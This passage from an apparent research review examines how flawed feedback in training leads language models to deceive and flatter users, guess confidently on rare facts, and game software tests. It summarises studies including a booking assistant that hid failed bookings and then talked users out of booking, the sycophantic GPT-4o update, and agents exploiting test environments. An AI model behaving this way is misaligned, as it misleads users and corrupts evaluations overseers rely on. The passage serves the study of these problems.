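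Filtering the training data worked better, but not reliably. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini rated harmful often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about its success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by casting doubt on their plans. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

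Like a grader, a filter can miss harmful behavior, and the model learns only from the conversations the filter lets through. If the filter removes open lies but misses gentle discouragement, gentle discouragement becomes the best remaining way to avoid a bad rating. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful from training on the borderline ones that were left.

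Williams and colleagues had no real users, and they chose settings in which they expected problems. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for users who follow harmful advice to be pleased with the result. The experiments show what training can do with misleading feedback, but not how much of it real users give.

### The GPT-4o update and the difference between users and raters

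A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard ChatGPT model, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, alongside changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

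OpenAI's checks before release also resemble the simulated experiments. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the positive results.

This is useful evidence for the third premise because it comes from a real system with real users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gave only an early assessment of how much each contributed. It also gives little direct support to the argument about rare cases. Feedback on ordinary conversations was plentiful, and users could see all of the flattery and rewarded it because they liked it. Many people also recognised the problem within days, which is unlikely to happen with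 a false date for a village church.

Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of exploitation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses and can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. The exception is when raters hold the conversation themselves and reveal something about themselves. Raters also have instructions to follow and no personal wish to hear that their plans are clever.

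A model doesn't need to know anything about its rater to exploit a gap in knowledge that nearly all raters share. Hardly any raters know when a particular church was built, so a tactic such as inventing a plausible source could fool most of them. Users are no better informed when they ask, but some learn the truth afterwards. A traveller whose booking never went through will discover this at the airport, long after giving the conversation a thumbs up, while a paid rater who approved the same conversation will probably never find out.

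## Wrong answers about rare facts: missing knowledge or rewarded guessing

A user who visits the village church may find 1424 carved over the door and realise that the assistant's date, 1524, was wrong, but she can't tell what caused the error. Training may have rewarded the false date because no checker caught it. Or the model may never have learned the true date, in which case it could have made the same mistake before anybody judged its answers. Missing knowledge is the main alternative explanation to the argument about rare cases, and the evidence for it is strong.

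### Facts that seldom appear in text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of pretraining documents that contain it. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The count is rough, because only a third of the documents they sampled contained enough information to answer the question.

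Two findings suggest that models do badly on rare facts because they saw few documents about them, rather than because the questions are harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest questions. A retraining experiment gave more direct evidence. The researchers deleted the documents behind a sample of questions and trained a new model on the remaining data. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only a little on those that had few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

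None of this involved raters or rewards, so much of the error on rare facts existed before any selection began. In the same study, Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by document count in each of five large text collections and found similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one company's pretraining text is therefore probably rare in another's, so a judge may share a policy's gaps even if a different developer trained it.

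*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), however, found almost no correlation between a medical concept's frequency and how often models invented a code for it. The models had to match medical terms to codes in a standard catalogue. The correlation was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. But the study counted frequency in its own dataset, and a concept that is common there may have a code that rarely appears in pretraining text.

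### What facts seen only once can measure

Missing knowledge doesn't explain why a model states a false date instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that good pretraining itself leads to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their result concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from a rule, such as a birthday or the date of a church.

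Suppose a collection of text contains ten statements of church dates, four about St Mary's, four about St Peter's, one about St Anne's and one about St Giles'. If we remove one at random, the chance that none of the other nine is about the same church is 2 in 10, because this happens only with St Anne's and St Giles'. An eleventh statement from the same source would relate to these ten almost as the removed statement relates to the other nine, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns a church missing from the collection. This estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of statements whose subject appears exactly once.

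A model that imitates the collection well will reproduce this pattern, so about 20% of the dates it writes will belong to churches it has never read about. It can't know those dates, and there are hundreds of possible years, so nearly all the dates it gives for these churches will be false. The unavoidable errors are about churches that never appeared, and St Anne's and St Giles' only indicate how many of those there are.

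In general,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − corrections

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Miscalibration here measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the kind of text it learned from.

The corrections can be large, and one in the 2023 version is 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so this correction alone is 82 percentage points and the bound guarantees very little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cuts it to 2/364, or about half a percentage point, and extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also proves that a calibrated model need not make many more errors than the bound requires. If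 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in a very large training text, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is about 20%.

The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published article usually appears in several places, so an invented reference must have some other cause, such as a model too small to store every title. The same is true of the genealogies in Chronicles. The result also depends on the definition of calibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that even a model that gives every statement the same probability can pass a calibration test that groups all statements together.

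A model can also avoid the errors by giving up calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) shifted a model's probability towards facts it had learned well, and hallucination fell. A program that looks answers up in a database, and says "I don't know" when it finds none, never invents a birthday. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

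It helps to split the error rate into two factors:

share of wrong answers = share of questions not answered correctly × share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining

Missing knowledge mostly determines the first factor. Later training can change the second for better or worse, depending on how it scores guesses.

### When a guess pays

Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. A guess is right with probability p, and the checker catches a wrong guess with probability c. If the checker accepts every right answer, a guess earns on average

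p + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p)

If an abstention earns a, guessing pays when

c < (1 − a) / (1 − p)

If the policy's guess on a question about the village church has a 20% chance of being right and an abstention earns 0.4, the threshold is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A checker that catches 90% of errors gives a guess 0.28 on average, so training favours abstention. One that catches 30% gives a guess 0.76, so training favours guessing. If the reward model scores every guess at these averages, the policy starts out guessing half the time, and β is 0.1, then in the exact solution the policy guesses 23% of the time with the better checker and 97% with the worse one.

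Rarity affects both sides of the inequality. A rarer fact has a smaller p, which lowers the threshold and makes guessing less attractive. But the threshold never falls below 1 − a, which is 0.6 here, so if a checker catches fewer than 60% of errors, guessing is the better strategy even when the guess is never right. Raters who mark down expressions of uncertainty lower a, which raises the threshold.

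Training can also reward guessing when the checker catches every error. With an answer key, c is 1, and a guess earns p on average. If the key marks "I don't know" as wrong, the reward for abstaining, a, is 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Better checkers would not fix this, because the flaw is in the scoring rule. This is a second alternative explanation to the argument about rare cases, because it can produce the same confident false dates without any missed errors.

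Kalai and colleagues argue that this rule explains why hallucinations survive later training. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a fairly good answer containing a false claim. Developers compete on these scores, which gives them a reason to build models that guess. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

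The point about scoring is arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less certain that scoring explains the behaviour of current models, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different scoring rules. Companies also choose their own training rewards, which may differ from benchmark scoring. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that later training reduces some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters are likely to recognise many of those, so this success is weak evidence about how training affects rare facts they can't check.

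### Calibration before and after training

If training encourages guessing, models should become more confident than their knowledge justifies. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave early evidence of this. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala saw this as the pattern their theorem predicts, in which training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. The exam can't confirm that interpretation, because the model couldn't abstain.

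In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each of a set of open questions, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten samples date the church to 1524, the model's confidence in 1524 is 70%, and a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. Base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated, but versions trained to follow instructions were not. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned at length before answering, so preference training is not the only cause of poor calibration.

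One explanation is that pretraining penalizes miscalibration. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements. Reinforcement learning has a different goal and does not create this pressure.

Preference training can make a model's answers more accurate even as it makes the model less calibrated. Suppose a base model gives one date 70% of the time and another 30%, and these rates match each date's chance of being right. Its sampled answers are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training on accurate rewards would teach the model to always give the more likely date, so it would be right 70% of the time but appear 100% confident.

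Training methods also differ in how they affect the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it in three ways on the same data. After fine-tuning on correct answers, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on average. After further reinforcement learning, the gap was 13.5 points, slightly smaller than before but only because accuracy had improved. Direct preference optimisation gave a similar result. Fine-tuning on correct answers can therefore repair the damage to calibration, at least in a small model.

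*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes preference collapse, a proposed cause of overconfidence in which training concentrates probability on the preferred answer and ignores alternatives that may be correct. This could affect both common and rare questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes RLHF's effect on false statements as still debated.

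### Paying for "I don't know"

Experiments that change the reward for abstention are more informative, because missing knowledge alone can't explain a change in how often a model guesses. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025), standard reinforcement learning on mathematics problems reduced models' refusals to answer unanswerable problems by more than 80% in some cases. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is good evidence that rewards can both teach guessing and undo it. But these problems differ from questions about rare facts, because a careful reader can see that a necessary number is missing, while nothing in a question about an obscure bishop shows whether the model knows the answer.

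*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared several models with counterparts trained to reason at length and found that the reasoning models hallucinated much more on three tests. This is weaker evidence than Shi and colleagues' experiment. Some of the reasoning models were trained only to imitate another model's reasoning, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the reward can't be the direct cause in those cases. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, also asks about common misconceptions rather than rare facts.

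*TruthRL* (2025) changes the scoring rule for factual questions. It uses the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, the algorithm treats them alike. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so an abstention always scores higher than a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026), a later study of abstention, reports that TruthRL reduced hallucination by 19.1%.

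According to *KARL* (2026), fixed scores of this kind can lead a policy to abstain so often early in training that it never recovers. Suppose a policy recalls a rare date in one attempt out of ten. In a group of eight answers, there is a 43% chance that none is right, and any abstention in that group then earns the best score. As abstentions become more common, right answers become rarer. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. This would be especially harmful for rare facts, since *Beyond Reasoning* found that training on facts the model almost never recalled produced most of the gain.

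These methods also rely on an answer key, which most rare questions from users lack. TruthRL's scores are equivalent to a = 0.5 on the earlier scale, so with p at 0.2, a rater must catch more than 62.5% of errors before abstaining scores better than guessing. A rater who catches 30% would still teach the model to guess. A heavier penalty for wrong answers can make up for weak checking. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering and setting the penalty to match. If it must be 90% confident, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and catching 13% of errors is then enough to make abstaining the better choice on the church question.

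The same penalty is too large for a topic that the rater knows well. If she catches 90% of errors about cooking, a policy that is right 80% of the time would earn more reward by not answering. Developers would have to vary the penalty with the rater's knowledge of each topic, but they have the least information about her knowledge of rare topics.

### Rewards that check each claim

Looking claims up is another way to catch errors. Kang and colleagues showed that such checks can reduce false claims in biographies, using a conservative reward model trained on a fact-checker's scores. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each answer in a preference dataset as factual or not, and corrects comparisons in which the preferred answer is the less factual one. The method needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer, but a person or an automated checker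 still has to supply it.

Checking each claim also gives a model an incentive to make fewer claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that the more factual of two answers tends to be shorter, because it leaves out false statements. Models trained on such pairs with direct preference optimisation learned to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, the researchers paired answers of similar length.

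A search tool can make guesses easier to catch when the reward is computed, and it can also supply missing knowledge when the user asks the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents made its accuracy depend less on how often a fact had appeared in pretraining. Some dependence remained because the search systems did somewhat worse on facts covered by few documents.

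### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that separates knowledge from guessing. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

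Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later showed GPT-6 Astra in first place on the same questions, with 44. In October 2026, the company launched a revised set without the questions that had become too easy. In the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

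The company also reports what it calls the hallucination rate, which is the second factor in the formula above. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. If the main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures for two of the leading models imply the results in the table.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
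|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. If it could detect which questions it was going to get wrong and had Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate, its wrong answers would fall from 22% to about 4%. The gap in their error rates therefore comes from how often they guess, while missing knowledge only limits how many errors guessing can produce.

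An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, guessed even more. According to Artificial Analysis, it got 57% of the original questions right and scored 20, which implies it was wrong on 37% and abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6%. In contrast, MiniCPM5-1B had a hallucination rate of 1% on those questions. A model with one billion parameters can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the others. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised set, 4%, but its overall score was not among the top three, which means it got at most about half the questions right.

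These comparisons show that models don't always guess when they lack the answer, but they don't show what makes a model guess, because the companies use different pretraining text, rewards and instructions. The questions are specialised, since they come from authoritative academic and industry sources, but some of the answers may appear in thousands of documents.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, an older test of short factual questions, shows the same trade-off. According to IBM, o4-mini appeared more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model but was wrong on 75% of questions, while the GPT-5 model abstained more and made fewer mistakes. Google's revised version has 1,000 questions, 22% of which ask for a date. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that the original questions were selected to be difficult for GPT-4, so they are a sample of one model's errors, which only partly overlap with rare facts.

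Companies' own figures are harder to use. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Fortune reports that these figures changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then back again. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions. Without a definition of the rate, nobody can compare it with Artificial Analysis's.

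### Whether the effect grows with rarity

The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment on the reasoning that models write before they answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on 3,609 factual questions, using a reward that depended only on the final answer. A model could reason that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still earn full reward for naming Everest as the highest mountain. The reward would reinforce the whole text, including the false claim.

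Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false claims. The researchers collected such claims from answers that had earned a reward and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Over the rest of training, the rate at which the models chose the false claim rose by 4.8 percentage points. For false claims about questions that were not in the training data, the rise was only 0.2 points. The models retained claims they had retracted within the same reasoning almost as well as claims they had not retracted. They also became less likely to abstain when asked about the false claims, by 7.2% on average.

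This is direct evidence for the third premise on factual questions. The checker approved the final answer without checking the reasoning, and training reinforced errors in that reasoning. The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false claim from a list doesn't mean the model would state it unprompted, though they found that the claims also became more probable as free text. Most of the training runs had no KL penalty, which might have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary preference training.

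The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, those with the fewest correct answers per group. GRPO may help explain this, because it usually divides the difference between each answer's score and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one answer in 16 is right, it is reinforced nearly four times as strongly as each right answer in a group where half are right, and so are any false claims in its reasoning. Questions about rare facts are often hard, so the effect might be strongest for them. But a question can also be hard because it is ambiguous or combines several familiar facts, and the study did not measure how often each fact appears in pretraining text.

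No published study seems to measure how the effect of preference training on guessing varies with the rarity of the fact. *Beyond Math and Code* sorted questions by popularity, but it reported gains in accuracy, which don't show whether the model has stopped guessing or still invents an answer when it fails to produce the right one.

Researchers could run such a test on an open model with public pretraining text. They could count the documents relevant to each question, as Kandpal and colleagues did, and record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each level of rarity before and after training. To separate the two remaining explanations, they could train one copy on raters' judgements and another on an answer key, with the same credit for abstention. If guessing rose equally in both copies, the scoring rule would be the likelier cause. If it rose more in the copy trained on raters'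 judgements, and most of all on the rarest facts, the likelier cause would be errors that raters missed.

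## Long tasks whose results are seen late or in part

A shop asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands, as well as writing answers. Businesses often move records between databases, so the topic is common in both prompts and pretraining text. Feedback on it can still be sparse, because the agent may take a hundred steps while the owner sees only the finished database, and she may not notice missing records until she needs them months later.

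### Why longer work gets weaker feedback

A developer with $500,000 to spend on raters at $100 an hour can buy 5,000 hours of their time. If comparing two short answers takes six minutes, that is enough for 50,000 comparisons. If each answer is a day's programming that takes two hours to review, a comparison takes four hours, and the same budget covers only 1,250. A fault that occurs in one answer out of 1,000 would turn up about 100 times among the short answers but only two or three times among the long ones, and raters would still have to notice it.

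Raters also tend to judge a long task as a whole. If they approve a task with one faulty step in a hundred, their approval reinforces that step along with the other 99. Atmakuru and Goyal saw something similar when a correct final answer reinforced false claims in the reasoning that led to it.

Training favours an overlooked fault only if the fault goes with higher approval. In long tasks it often does, because many faults are shortcuts that save time. Suppose an agent with a limited number of steps finishes 90% of jobs if it skips a final comparison of the old and new records, and 70% if it makes the comparison. Suppose also that the owner approves every finished job. If the reward model learns these averages and β is 0.1, the exact solution raises the share of jobs in which the agent skips the comparison from 50% to 88%.

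Showing raters more of the work would help in this example, as it would with Lang and colleagues' hidden error messages and the simulated booking assistant that concealed its failures. But even raters who see every step can't observe consequences that occur after they give their ratings.

### Checking a sample of the steps

Developers can save money by having raters inspect only some of the steps. If one step in a 100-step job is faulty and a rater inspects five at random, she misses the fault 95% of the time. Her chance of finding it equals the share of steps she inspects, so she has to inspect 90 steps for a 90% chance. Even if ten steps are faulty, she misses all of them 58% of the time when she inspects five at random.

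Sampling works much better on repeated mistakes. If the agent makes the same mistake in every job, a rater who inspects five steps in each of 100 jobs has a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once. The developers can then check every job for it. Sampling can therefore reveal an agent's habits, though it is a poor way to decide which individual jobs deserve a reward.

As with guessing, a heavy penalty can make up for weak checking. In the database example, skipping the comparison gained the agent 0.2 points. If inspectors catch 5% of omissions, the penalty has to exceed 3.8 points, 19 times the gain, to make skipping a losing choice. If they recognise only half of the omissions they look at, and so catch 2.5%, it has to exceed 7.8 points. Penalties this large do harm when inspectors are wrong. An inspector who objects to 1% of sound steps will find fault with about 5% of flawless jobs, and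 the agent will lose several points on each of those jobs.

A rater can sample from the steps a critic model flags instead of from all the steps. If the critic flags ten steps, and these include the faulty one 80% of the time, a rater who checks five of the ten at random will find it 40% of the time. Checking single steps won't reveal a fault in how the steps fit together, such as two sensible changes that conflict.

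### Rating the work after its consequences

Raters could instead judge after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated consequences in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). In their main setting, a shop's chatbot had access to the features of three products, such as televisions, and the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution.

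A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. In one version of the experiment, it chose the shop straight after deciding what to buy. In another, it first learned whether the products it had bought met the requirement. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons from each version.

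They also scored what the customer actually got. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score was 1.

After reinforcement learning on immediate choices, a seven-billion-parameter model had an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the customers' average score was −0.71, so at least 71% of the simulated customers had bought something that lacked the feature they needed. After training on choices made with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the average score was 0.18.

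The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from two eight-billion-parameter models, one trained each way. Each person used only one model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
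| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two models. Shopping is also an ordinary subject, so this is good evidence that late consequences can mislead training even when the topic isn't rare. Training on immediate choices also did harm outside shopping. It lowered accuracy from 57% to 50% on a separate test of whether a model can recognise false answers to questions, while accuracy after training with hindsight was 58%.

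People tested the finished models but did not supply the training feedback. To check that the simulated customer was realistic, Liang and colleagues compared its choice of shop with the majority choice of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, since a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about one time in 18.

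The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for the method to help. A chatbot's claims can change what the customer expects but not the simulated outcome of a given purchase, so the chatbot gains little by raising false expectations. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model, which was less accurate, the average score was still positive, at 0.12.

How far ahead the rater has to see depends on how quickly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains when she sees N steps beyond the end of the conversation. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, then, as a share of the whole range of possible values, the limit is

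γ^(N+1)

Ten steps of hindsight reduce it to 31% when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only to 90% when γ is 0.99. The higher value fits cases where distant consequences matter nearly as much as early ones, such as a program that fails after a year.

Hindsight also leaves gaps if it covers only the option the customer chose. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. It had adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome gave the customer no reason to complain about paying $180 too much.

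Simulating the outcome of a long task is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. To predict that the shop will be unable to contact some of its customers, the simulator has to notice that their records are missing, which the owner overlooked. Waiting for the real outcome avoids this problem, but the feedback may arrive after the company has replaced the model. With software, it is often quicker to run the program and see whether it works.

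### Tests that reject right work

A test suite does this automatically. Once someone has written the tests, running them takes very little effort, even if the work they check took a person days. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, works this way. Epoch AI explains that a model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). One set of tests checks that the patch solves the problem, and another checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

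Tests can reject correct solutions or accept incorrect ones. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit can't show how common such flaws are in the other problems, because it didn't sample from the whole benchmark. But even if all the others were sound, 82 flawed problems would be 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed in some way.

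A smaller check found much less of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had failed the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two findings are compatible, because a test might reject correct work even if the particular patch it rejected was wrong.

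A test that rejects every right solution mostly wastes training, because GRPO gets no learning signal when all attempts score 0. The greater danger is that some other kind of answer passes. Suppose a policy's genuine attempts solve a problem 30% of the time, and a shortcut that doesn't solve it passes 20% of the time. If the tests accept every right solution, genuine attempts score 0.3 on average and the shortcut scores 0.2. If the tests reject half of the right solutions, genuine attempts average only 0.15, and the shortcut becomes the higher-scoring strategy.

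Flawed tests can also reward memorization. If a test calls a new function by a name that the description never mentions, a good programmer will probably fail it, while a model that has seen the project's own fix may pass. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) cites both of OpenAI's objections, contamination and test design, as limits on what the benchmark can measure.

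### Tests that accept unfinished or wrong work

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with a full review to find out what tests miss. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed 15 of its submissions, none was ready to use.

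Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and only one of those had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. The tests therefore checked fairly well whether the code worked, but gave little information about the rest of the job.

METR's larger study in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

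After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. The maintainers complained about poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failures to solve the problem at all. The result was very similar when METR counted a patch as good if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

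Some rejected patches aren't false passes in the strict sense, because untidy code may do exactly what the user asked. Such code causes problems later, when somebody has to change it, and Baker reports that programmers discussing the study made the same point. A test that runs on the day of submission can't measure those later problems, so training on the test doesn't teach a model to avoid untidy code.

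These results may overstate the gap in real use. The models had one attempt at each problem and no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. All five models are also much older than current ones.

A gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers doesn't by itself show that training exploits the tests, because tests could miss the same faults in code written by people or by models that had never trained on tests. If training were exploiting the tests, test scores should rise faster than acceptance. They did, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence that tests accept work that experts would reject, but weak evidence that the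 gap is growing.

### Agents that exploit the tests

Some models go further and look for ways to pass without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more of this cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

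The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate that excludes cheating attempts is especially uncertain because it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Such tasks are already scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the data behind METR's 2025 results had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours.

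The evaluation did not train the model, so it can't show where the behaviour came from. But if a developer rewarded a model for passing tests like these without checking for cheating, the attempts that raise the estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270 would earn the same reward as real solutions.

METR could separate the two because it looked for cheating and had access to the model's reasoning. Other evidence suggests that obvious cheating is not hard to find. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and compared several detection methods with human review. A model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding tests that the agents had never seen improved detection only minimally. This favours reading what an agent did over writing more tests, at least for clear violations.

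In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) concluded that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Later results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, showed that this isn't true of every capable model. The table gives the reward hacking rates for five of the models, taken from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

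| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

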